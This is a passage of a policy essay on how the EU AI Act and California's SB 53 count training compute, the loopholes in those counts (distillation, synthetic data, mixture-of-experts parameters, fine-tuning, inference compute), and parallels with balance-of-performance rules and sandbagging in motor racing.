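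Testing is also exempt, including red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If testing counted, developers close to the threshold would have a reason to do less of it. The exemption covers only "purely diagnostic" work, so it should not cover a test whose answers the developer then uses as training data. A developer can still use test results to decide which version of a model to develop further.

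The exemption for experiments is broader. A provider need not count work that improved the model only through what its staff learned, such as research into better training methods or failed attempts to make synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned experiments, because they see these as adding to general knowledge, much as published research does. The compute used in one experiment would also be hard to divide among all the models that benefited from it. But a rich company can train many trial models, find the best training recipe and count only the final run. A small company that reaches the same total without those trials will probably have a worse model.

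Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt from the count because, according to the European Commission, developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. As worded, though, the exemption applies even if the developer generated the data itself. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 2.1 × 10^24 to generate data for it. The counted total is 1.06 × 10^25 if the developer keeps the data private but only 8.5 × 10^24 if it publishes the data first. The drawback of using this loophole is that rivals could then use the data too.

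The most important exemption is probably for distillation, in which a new model is trained on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The provider need not count the parent's training. Counting it would be difficult because the parent may belong to another company that has never disclosed its compute, and one parent may be used to train many models. Erben and colleagues also found no reliable way to work out how much of a model's capability came from the parent's training. But the exemption applies to parents of any size, so a company could train one far above 10^25, keep it in-house and sell a smaller model without counting any of the parent's training. Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard at leading companies, citing Meta's smaller Llama 4 models, which were distilled from a larger one called Behemoth.

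Despite the exemption, the parent's operations count when it generates private synthetic data, and presumably also when it is used to train the new model in other ways.

Reward models are exempt on similar terms. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns from the scores that a separate reward model gives them. A developer can often use one reward model to train several others, which makes it hard to assign its compute to any one of them. But its quality strongly affects what the main model learns, and according to Epoch AI a developer may generate millions of answers to build one. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the total compute, so it is unclear how much this exemption leaves out. The amount will probably grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

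### Total and active parameters

Many large models have two parameter counts, even though parameters look easier to count than operations. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Its total parameter count includes every parameter in the model, while its active count includes only those used for a given token.

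DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how far apart these can be. DeepSeek's technical report gives it 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The design formula then gives two very different answers:

- by active parameters, 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- by total parameters, 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

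The estimated training compute of a mixture-of-experts model can be a third of the EU threshold if only active parameters (those used for each token) are counted, and six times the threshold if all parameters are counted. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for certain dense models and has no separate rule for mixture-of-experts models. Erben and colleagues recommend using active parameters.

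DeepSeek's reported hardware use supports the lower count of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, so each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is realistic. To perform 6 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have needed to run at about three times its theoretical peak, even in the fast 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of the training, so the larger figure includes operations that never took place.

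A rule based on parameter count has to specify whether it counts total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 would be far over a limit of 100 billion total parameters but well under a limit of 100 billion active ones. If the limit applied to active parameters, a developer could keep adding experts without using more parameters for each token. If it applied to total parameters, developers would have a reason to return to dense models, which do more computation for the same total. The designation criteria in Annex XIII mention parameters but don't specify which kind.

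Recital 98 of the Act also leaves unclear whether to count total or active parameters. It describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to count as general-purpose models. The choice makes no difference for DeepSeek-V3, which has more than a billion on either count, but it could matter for a small mixture-of-experts model with three billion total parameters and half a billion active ones.

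Even a clearly defined parameter count would leave out the amount of training. One language model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It is below the recital's figure for parameters but above the Commission's guide figure for compute. The 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier is above the parameter figure but below the compute figure. A developer could therefore stay under a parameter limit by training a smaller model for longer. The Commission preferred compute partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number.

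### Seven principles for a stricter count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out to design a count that developers could not easily manipulate. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including parent models and discarded training runs.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.
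3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical to obtain.
5. Require an itemised report that regulators can audit, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

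One argument for setting both a cost and a compute threshold is that a developer can trade money for compute. Hiring people to write training data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating the data with a model is cheap but uses a lot. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, however, a newly trained model would have had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying under either one.

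They use DeepSeek-V3 to show what a narrow count leaves out. DeepSeek reported a direct cost of under $6 million for V3, which excluded the training of R1, a stronger model used to help train V3. Counting R1's compute would probably not have put V3 over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up about 20 per cent of R1's compute. If R1's pre-training took as much compute as V3's, R1 used a total of about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding that to V3's own compute gives 7.4 × 10^24. Counting the compute of a larger teacher model could easily put a model over the threshold.

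The table compares their approach with the EU count and with the proposal by the Commission's outside experts. Some entries apply a general principle to a case the source does not name.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Left out if other models could reuse it | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Left out, unless the same developer released it recently |
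| Training a distillation parent | Left out | Left out | Counts, unless someone else released the parent openly |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Usually left out | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Fine-tuning only for safety | Counts | Counts | Left out |

Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt safety training from the compute count, so that they do not skip it to stay under a threshold. Erben and colleagues reply that safety training is often hard to tell apart from capability training and can also improve a model's abilities. An exemption would give developers a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues recognise this risk and would make developers justify each exemption in the itemised report. The EU requires less detail. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its total compute to two significant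 figures and describe how it made the estimate.

Casper and colleagues also criticize the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, which recommended in 2024 that developers leave repeated calculations and discarded branches out of the count. The Commission later exempted repeated calculations and many failed experiments. These exemptions may still be justified, but they benefit companies that had asked for something similar.

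### The count in California

SB 53 has a much shorter counting rule. The count includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. The law does not mention synthetic data, parent models used in distillation or reward models, and it has no error margin.

California's count may be narrower than the EU's for synthetic data, because a developer could argue that generating it is not part of a "training run". To leave out a parent model's training compute, a developer in the EU can rely on a written exemption, at least until the Commission changes it or a court disagrees. In California, the developer would have to persuade the authorities that the parent's training was not part of the new model's.

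California's threshold counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's counts only floating-point operations. Integer arithmetic uses whole numbers, and floating-point arithmetic uses numbers with a movable decimal point. Developers still train most large models with floating-point arithmetic, but researchers have built experimental ones, such as BitNet, that replace many of the multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the design formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. They derived that figure from energy use rather than from a count of operations, so it probably overstates the effect on the count. But if developers learned to train large models mainly with integers, California's threshold would cover most of that computation and the EU's would not.

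## How can a model become more capable without crossing a compute threshold?

Developers can get very different amounts of capability out of the same counted compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four ways to get more: fine-tuning, using one model to train another, expanding a small model into a larger one, and running more computation when the model answers. The European Commission's guidelines on counting compute have since closed some of these gaps and confirmed others. Other writers have added systems of several models, better algorithms, and training spread over several sites.

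Researchers usually measure the gain by how much less training compute a model needs to match another's performance. If a technique saves 60 per cent, a model trained with it can match one trained without it on 2.5 times as many counted operations.

### Distillation

Developers can train a distilled model, or "student", on text generated by a larger "parent" model, or train it to match the probabilities that the parent assigns to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen word alone. Companies usually distill models because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

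In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. Epoch AI cites a larger saving for DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of its parent's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the parent's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. This is probably too high, because they infer it partly from how much smaller distilled models are than their parents, and a much smaller model is often somewhat worse. The 60 per cent figure is a better guide because it compares models of equal performance, although those models were far smaller than any trained with close to 10^25 FLOP.

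They also report results for "reincarnation", a related technique in which a new agent learns from one already trained by trial and error. Matching the old agent took 10 to 15 times less compute than training from scratch, but beating it took only 2 to 5 times less. If language models behave similarly, distillation is better for catching up with a model above the threshold than for overtaking it.

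In an example of the EU count, a developer trains a student model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A parent model with 400 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens, which the developer keeps private. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
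| Training the student | 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Parent writes 2 trillion tokens | 2 × 400 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the parent, if also on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 400 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The counted total is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. It excludes the parent model's training, so it would be the same if that training had used a hundred times more compute. Including the parent's training would bring the total to about 4.4 × 10^25.

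However, the parent can write only about 4.6 trillion tokens, including discarded text, before the total reaches 10^25 operations. Copying the parent's probabilities could take much more compute. If the parent had to process all 15 trillion tokens, that alone would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The exemption covers training the parent but not running it, so this version of the student would probably be over the threshold.

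Pistillo and Villalobos propose either giving a student the heavier duties whenever its parent is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for any model made this way, to 10^24 in the EU. Either rule would cover the student in the example. The first would also cover a tiny student with a small fraction of its parent's abilities. New York's original law avoided this problem by covering only distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The first rule also depends on regulators finding parents that companies never release. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, suggests requiring developers to disclose which models theirs learned from.

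### Does a distilled model inherit its parent's status?

The exemption for a parent's training determines which compute counts towards the student's total. When a provider distils its own model, it also matters whether the law treats parent and student as one model. If it does, and the parent is in the systemic-risk class, so is the student, however little compute its own training took.

The European Commission partly supports that view. Its guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends, so they define a model's lifecycle broadly, to include everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run. The law firm DLA Piper goes further and argues that a company distilling a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take the original's training compute into account, so the smaller version remains a general-purpose model.

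DLA Piper's reading is hard to reconcile with the counting annex, which leaves out compute used to train a parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission seems to have considered the case in which parent and student are the same model, and to have excluded the parent's training even then. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) also reads the lifecycle broadly, but it discusses a provider's changes to an existing model and does not mention distillation.

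The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because the guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. The student in the example had its own such run, on 15 trillion tokens, so there is a good case for treating it as a separate model. If a developer instead makes a student by cutting down the parent and briefly retraining what remains, the student has no such run. It also reuses the parent's parameters, and the compute behind those counts in any case. It is harder to classify a student that starts from scratch but learns from a modest amount of the parent's output.

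The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so a parent model that never leaves the company may have no status to pass on to its student. But the Commission also treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Generating training data for a commercial student could arguably be such a process. The Commission has not said so, and it could avoid the question by designating the student directly.

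### Fine-tuning and expansion

Fine-tuning is the simplest of the four routes. A developer stops pre-training below the threshold, then fine-tunes the model on enough general data to make it as capable as a model above the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order did not make clear whether the compute used for fine-tuning counted. The EU and California both count it, so splitting the training run in two does not keep a developer under the threshold there.

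A single total still counts all operations equally, although some improve a model more than others. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reasoning training, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had this training and probably needed less than 10 per cent more compute to train. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. However, OpenAI has not disclosed how it made o1, and o1 also does more computation per answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

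DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check the answers, so the same compute may produce smaller gains in other subjects.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the United States to count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. They wanted to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1 per cent, but still catch what they call disguised retraining. They derived the figure from a scaling law in which 14.4 per cent more compute cuts prediction error by 2 per cent, just enough to distinguish from noise. That assumes fine-tuning improves a model only as much as extra pre-training would. Reasoning training suggests that fine-tuning can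 do much better. In their footnotes, they also mention a technique that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute, which a 15 per cent cut-off would have missed.

In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger one and continues training. Because this reuses the small model's training, the larger one takes less compute to train. Published savings range from 20 to 76 per cent, mostly from experiments on models that are tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a cautious view.

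The EU already counts the compute behind the small model, so a developer can't hide any of the training this way. The remaining advantage is an ordinary gain in efficiency, and it is not obvious why this technique should have its own threshold when other efficient techniques do not.

### Modifying another company's model

Different rules apply when a company further trains a model that another company made. It becomes the modified model's provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third figure mentioned earlier as a guide to whether a change is significant. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that small changes should not burden them with all of a provider's duties.

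The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if not. This can make the rule much stricter. A company modifying a model trained with 10^27 FLOP could use 3.3 × 10^26 if it knew the original's compute, but only 3.3 × 10^24 if it didn't.

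Above a third, the new provider's ordinary duties cover only its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes the modified one is too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on all the safety and security duties.

Modifications that each use less than a third of the original model's compute can still take a model past 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its provider has no systemic-risk duties. Another company then modifies it using 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of the original. The modified model has taken about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but neither company would normally have a provider's duties for it. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the compute of the model they received, even a model that started at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 1.1 × 10^25. The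 guidelines leave open whether the later companies should compare the compute they add with that of the first model or the latest one.

DLA Piper doubts that a third is the right threshold, because it has seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with far less compute. The scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used supports this doubt, since it predicts that a third more compute cuts prediction error by about 4 per cent, twice the change they considered detectable. The European Commission could still find a significant change below the threshold, since a third is only a guide. Its *General FAQ* is worded more firmly, stating that companies become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third.

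The Commission once planned to apply the same fraction to original providers. Under its spring 2025 draft, a provider that changed its own model with more than a third of the original compute would have made a new model (Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*). In the final version, the fraction applies only to other companies (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

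None of this applies to a company that distils somebody else's model. The company trains a new model (the "student") on the other model's answers without changing that other model, so it is the student's provider from the start, and the student's compute is counted separately.

### More computation when the model answers

Training compute is fixed once training ends, but a developer or user can keep increasing inference compute. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and a program can pick the best one. This makes commercial sense because the customer pays for the extra compute only on questions where a better answer is worth the extra money.

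Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. These are rough figures from a few benchmarks.

Caparelli Piochi points to DeepSeek-R1, which matched the results OpenAI reported for o1. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, so a model below the threshold could reach the frontier of its time. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute R1 saved.

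Cost limits this route. An answer that takes a thousand times as much computation costs roughly a thousand times as much, which a company might pay for a hard research problem but not for routine customer service. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the route may therefore matter less than it seems.

They would convert extra inference into training compute and add it to the count. Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that normally uses about 10^11 operations per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, the law would treat the model as if training had taken 10^26 FLOP. But the conversion rate varies by task, and users often choose how much compute each request uses.

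Caparelli Piochi would leave the training compute count unchanged and regulate the reasoning budget. Developers would declare the largest budget a customer can select, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. This is easier to apply because it needs no exchange rate between training and inference compute. But Caparelli Piochi wants to put these requirements in the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be exempt unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk. Once people can download a model, its developer no longer controls the reasoning budget and can only publish advice about it.

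### Several models working together

A product can also be more capable than any model inside it. Developers connect models to web search, databases and programs that run code, and have one model divide a job among others. According to Caparelli Piochi, a single task may involve hundreds of calls to a model, and the total inference compute can exceed the compute used to train the model. Companies build such systems because customers want finished work rather than text. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as a product that gets much of its ability from the tools around the model.

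Connecting models and tools adds nothing to the FLOP count, so the resulting gain in capability cannot be expressed per counted FLOP. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, for the same training compute.

The EU threshold applies to each model separately. A developer that merges several models must add up their compute, but if it keeps them separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, each model can stay well below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, attributes this to the AI Act's wording, which covers "models" and not "systems" or agents. Caputo also argues that the EU has implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch, and that reasoning methods could let many more reach the frontier.

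Epoch AI suggests regulating either the applications where the serious risks arise or the whole organisation. Regulating the organisation would remove the need to decide where one model stops and the next begins, but it would also cover a large company's harmless models unless the duties depended on risk in some other way.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms save money, so developers have reason to pursue them even without a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate cited earlier, a developer in December 2026 would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to match what 10^25 FLOP achieved when the AI Act came into force in August 2024.

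Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* claims that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. It puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. Some of that progress may have come from distillation or longer training, and benchmarks do not cover everything GPT-4 could do.

The proposed fix is to lower the threshold regularly. Epoch AI thinks this would be enough if better pre-training were the only change, but not now that developers gain capability in many other ways.

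### Training spread over sites and companies

A developer can train one model in several data centres at once. Hyperdimensional explains that this spreads the demand for electricity and lets companies, start-ups and universities pool spare chips. The chips must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters, so distance slows training. When the article appeared in about late 2024, it was unclear whether a training run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip.

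Splitting a training run among data centres could get around some proposed US rules, though it would not make the model any more capable per FLOP. The proposals would have required data centres to check the identity of any customer renting enough compute to train a very large model. A customer could divide the run among three or four data centres and stay under the limit at each. To prevent this, regulators would have to combine records from different data-centre companies. Hyperdimensional instead treats the problem as a reason not to build lasting rules on compute at all. Splitting a run does not lower the count in the EU, where the provider must add up the operations wherever they took place.

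Dividing the work among legal entities also does little to help a developer avoid the threshold. If a consortium commissions a model, the Commission usually treats either the coordinator or the consortium itself as the provider. Training that a subsidiary does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The chain of independent modifiers described above is harder to deal with, because no company in it acts for another.

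### The closest matches in racing

| Route | Kind of gap | Closest racing case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Wording | Dauer 962, a prototype that raced as a road car | Everyone knew the car's origins, but a parent model can be secret |
| Modification below one third | Wording | Brabham's fan, legal if cooling was over half its function | Brabham's lawyers chose the fraction; here the regulator did |
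| More inference compute | Test | The alleged 2026 compression trick | Users can also raise the inference compute |
| Several models | Wording | Lotus 88, with two chassis | The tribunal rejected the Lotus |
| Several companies | Wording | Sister divisions and the spending cap | Nobody proved that racing teams had done it |
| Several sites | None | None | A car is in one place when inspectors check it |
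| Reasoning training, expansion, better algorithms | None | More power from a limited fuel flow | Racing's rule-makers wanted that efficiency |

The dispute over distilled models also resembles the argument in the double diffuser case over whether a car's floor was one surface or several. A provider would find it harder to argue that its student is a separate model than Brawn found it to argue its point about the floor, because the Commission has written that it understands "model" broadly. But the provider can rely on an explicit exemption when compute is counted, and Brawn had no such exemption.

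Caparelli Piochi's proposal to test models at their largest reasoning budget resembles the FIA's decision to test engines hot. The FIA could choose 130°C because racing engines run within a known range of temperatures. A company that sells access to its model can likewise limit how much reasoning the model does at inference, but nobody can set that limit for a model that people run on their own computers.

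## What happens when a rule measures performance itself?

The law counts operations rather than abilities, so developers can get more out of the same operation count. An obvious fix is to regulate what a car or a model can do. A distilled model's low operation count would not help its developer if regulators tested the model's abilities directly, and a clever diffuser would not help a racing team if officials slowed down any car that proved too fast.

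A rule that measures performance can be gamed because the team or developer controls that performance. Under an ordinary technical rule, a racing team wants its car to be as fast as possible and hides only how it achieved that speed. If officials slow the fastest cars or help the slowest, the team has a reason to look slow while they are watching. Deliberately performing below one's ability to get more lenient treatment is called sandbagging.

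### Balance of performance in endurance racing

The top class of the World Endurance Championship, called Hypercar, admits cars built to two rulebooks. According to RACER's *FIA WEC class guide*, one gives manufacturers nearly complete design freedom, while the other makes them buy a chassis from one of four approved suppliers and use a standard hybrid system. The championship is organised by the FIA and the Automobile Club de l'Ouest (ACO), which runs the Le Mans 24 Hours. To keep the cars close in performance, they adjust the weight and power of each manufacturer's car, which they call balance of performance. *Moving target* (Kilbey, 2026) gives their aims as parity and cost control.

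According to Pit Debrief's *BoP explained*, officials inspect and measure each car before it races, including its aerodynamics, which must fall within a narrow range. They then use data from sensors on the cars during tests and races to adjust the limits on weight, power and energy.

Officials can act very fast when a rule measures performance itself. The FIA's *Balance of Performance for Hypercar category* (2025), a decision dated 7 July, set new figures "with immediate application" and allowed no appeal. The officials did not have to show that anyone had broken a rule or find out where a car's speed came from. By comparison, the Formula 1 loopholes described earlier took a median of 189 days to close.

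The organisers can also get the balance wrong. In 2025 they tried to compensate for the entire measured gap between cars. The ACO's president, Pierre Fillon, admitted in The Race's *WEC's bold 2026 plan could actually work* (2025) that this had produced "an overcorrection that created performance gaps". Full compensation also rewards sandbagging the most, since a team gets extra power or less weight for every tenth of a second it hides.

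For 2026 the organisers added a success handicap, which slows cars that have recently done well. A team can hold back in a test session without hurting its race results, but it can reduce this handicap only by doing worse in races. The organisers also stopped publishing the figures for each car, saying they wanted to prevent speculation and misinterpretation (*WEC to stop publishing BoP figures in 2026*, 2026). Secrecy may also make it harder for a manufacturer to work out how much it would gain by holding back, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the balance is fair.

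### Lamborghini at Daytona in 2016

The best-documented penalty for sandbagging comes from the International Motor Sports Association (IMSA), which runs a North American championship with its own balance of performance. At the Daytona 24 Hours in January 2016, five Lamborghini Huracáns from four teams raced in a class for modified road cars. The fastest lapped in 1 minute 45.873 seconds, 1.343 seconds faster than the best lap by the Audi that won the class. Lamborghinis also recorded 72 of the 75 highest top speeds, according to RACER's *IMSA Lamborghini punished for Rolex 24 violations* (2016). IMSA took engines from the Lamborghinis and tested them against the winning Audi's engine.

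In February IMSA added a stop plus five minutes to each Lamborghini's race time. It also took championship points from the manufacturer and fined it $25,000 (DailySportsCar, *Lamborghini & Its Customer Teams Penalised After Daytona Investigation*, 2016). The best-placed Lamborghini dropped from fifth to tenth in its class.

The rule quoted in Autosport's *Lamborghini punished for Daytona 24 Hours sandbagging* covers anyone who deliberately gives false information or tries to influence the balancing process, and anyone who "displays a level of performance beyond the expected result". Under that last part, IMSA did not need to prove that Lamborghini had held back on purpose, and its bulletin referred only to "observed performance".

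Lamborghini replied that its cars had always complied with the technical regulations and had passed both the post-race inspection and further engine tests (RACER's *Lamborghini questions Daytona penalty* (2016)). Compliance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a legal car can still be driven below its real pace beforehand. But the lap times don't prove intent either, since IMSA might have misjudged a new car.

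The penalty was fairly small compared with the possible gain. A car that was 1.343 seconds a lap faster would make up five minutes in about 223 laps, or six and a half hours of a 24-hour race. The Lamborghinis clearly did not keep up that advantage, since none finished higher than fifth, but a faster and more reliable car could have taken the penalty and still won.

### Formula 1's help for weaker engines

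Formula 1 does not use balance of performance, but in 2026 it introduced a scheme that also depends on measuring which engines are weak. Manufacturers must register their engine designs with the FIA, a step called homologation, and can then change them only at set times, so a manufacturer whose engine was weak when the new rules began could stay behind for years. The FIA lets such a manufacturer make extra upgrades and spend more on development under the scheme, which is called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO).

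The FIA's *Power Ups* (2026) explains the measurement. A modern Formula 1 power unit combines a combustion engine with an electrical system, and the FIA rates only the combustion engine. It calculates an index from shaft torque, engine speed and the electric motor's power, with a weighting for how much power affects lap time. It makes no correction for fluid temperatures or the car's aerodynamics, although these can affect the result. A manufacturer's concessions depend on how far its index is below the best one:

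| Deficit to the best engine | Extra upgrades this season | Extra upgrades next season | Spending allowed outside the cost cap, per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2% to under 4% | 1 | 1 | up to $3 million |
| 4% to under 6% | 2 | 2 | up to $4.65 million |
| 6% to under 8% | 2 | 2 | up to $6.35 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 2 | 2 | up to $8 million |
| 10% or more | 2 | 2 | up to $11 million |

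In 2026 only, a manufacturer in the last band could also bring forward up to $8 million of spending from later periods.

The FIA's Nikolas Tombazis insists that this is not balance of performance, because nobody gets a higher fuel flow or a lighter car. That difference changes what a competitor can gain by sandbagging. An endurance team that hides its speed can get more power for the next race, whereas a Formula 1 manufacturer gets permission to spend money on an improvement its engineers still have to find.

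The FIA measured the engines in three periods:

| Period | Races | Findings published | Extra upgrades granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5, Australia to Canada | Leaked in June, official on 26 August | Mercedes one per season; Audi, Ferrari and Honda two; Red Bull none |
| 2 | 6–11, Monaco to Hungary | 26 August | None |
| 3 | 12–18, Netherlands to United States | 10 November | None |

The last two results are less informative than they seem. Medland (2026), in *No F1 power adjustments after latest FIA analysis*, reported in August that the original order still stood: Red Bull first, Mercedes 2 to 4 per cent behind, and the rest more than 4 per cent behind. But upgrades do not accumulate within a season, so the order could have changed without leading to a new grant. According to The Race's *What F1's new engine verdict has*, Mercedes could have been anywhere from just under 2 per cent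 ahead of Red Bull to just under 4 per cent behind, though its sources thought little had changed.

We can learn even less about Red Bull from the third result, because a manufacturer that received nothing in the first two periods cannot qualify in the third. Red Bull would have got no upgrade however far it had fallen behind. The FIA's statement, in Prokerala's *No F1 manufacturer to get extra upgrade tokens* (2026), confirmed only that the gaps had "evolved".

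### The dispute over Red Bull's top rating

Mercedes won all five races in the first period and Red Bull won none, yet the FIA rated Red Bull's engine the best. A Red Bull representative quoted in GPblog's *FIA keeps Red Bull Racing in suspense over controversial decision* said the team had not seen "one single data sample" that put its engine ahead. The scheme allows no appeal, so Red Bull asked the FIA to look at the data again. The FIA did, and kept its rating.

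Toto Wolff of Mercedes said that Red Bull had the most powerful power unit. Red Bull's team boss, Laurent Mekies, replied, "Toto is right," according to Autosport's *Red Bull officially named F1's best engine* (2026).

The FIA and Wolff can both be right, because they were describing different things. *F1 agrees gradual engine rule changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026) gives the planned 2026 power split as 53 per cent combustion and 47 per cent electrical. If Mercedes was 3 per cent behind on combustion, it lost about 1.6 per cent of total power, which an electrical system delivering 3.4 per cent more would have made up.

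The manufacturers had wanted a narrow measure. In a statement quoted in *F1 Engine Regulations Brand 'A Farce' as Red Bull Penalized Despite Struggles* (Hunt, 2026), Tombazis recalled that the FIA had offered in spring 2025 to consider factors such as turbo pressure, but the manufacturers' "universal position" was to keep the measure simple.

A more serious weakness is that a manufacturer can spend its concessions on parts that the FIA does not rate, including the electrical system. It can then make its car faster without improving its combustion engine, stay in the same band and receive the spending allowance again. If Mercedes was 2 to 4 per cent behind in all three periods, it was entitled to up to $9 million in 2026. The Race reports that Mercedes's changes in Austria were mostly to the battery and would hardly have affected its rating.

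None of this shows that Mercedes held its combustion engine back, and that would be an odd result for a manufacturer whose rivals spent the winter accusing it of running too high a compression ratio. Tombazis doubts that any manufacturer would hold back for long. In *Tombazis open to ADUO changes for 2027* (2026), he asks "What's the point of opportunities" if the aim isn't ultimately to be on top. This is a good reason to doubt permanent sandbagging, but a weaker reason to doubt that a manufacturer would delay an improvement until after a measurement period, or work on the electrical side first because combustion gains would cost it money.

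Tombazis would like the index to cover the whole power unit. By 10 November the FIA had confirmed it was discussing refinements with the manufacturers but had announced no change for 2027. The Race notes that a change needs the support of a majority of manufacturers, and four of the five currently receive concessions. The index will become slightly more representative anyway, because the agreed engine rules raise the combustion share of power to 58 per cent in 2027 and 60 per cent from 2028.

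### Benchmark scores as advertising

AI developers have so far had the opposite incentive, because a high benchmark score attracts customers, investors and staff. LMArena, a public website, shows how they can raise a score without improving the product. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns millions of votes into ratings much like those in chess, where a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the time.

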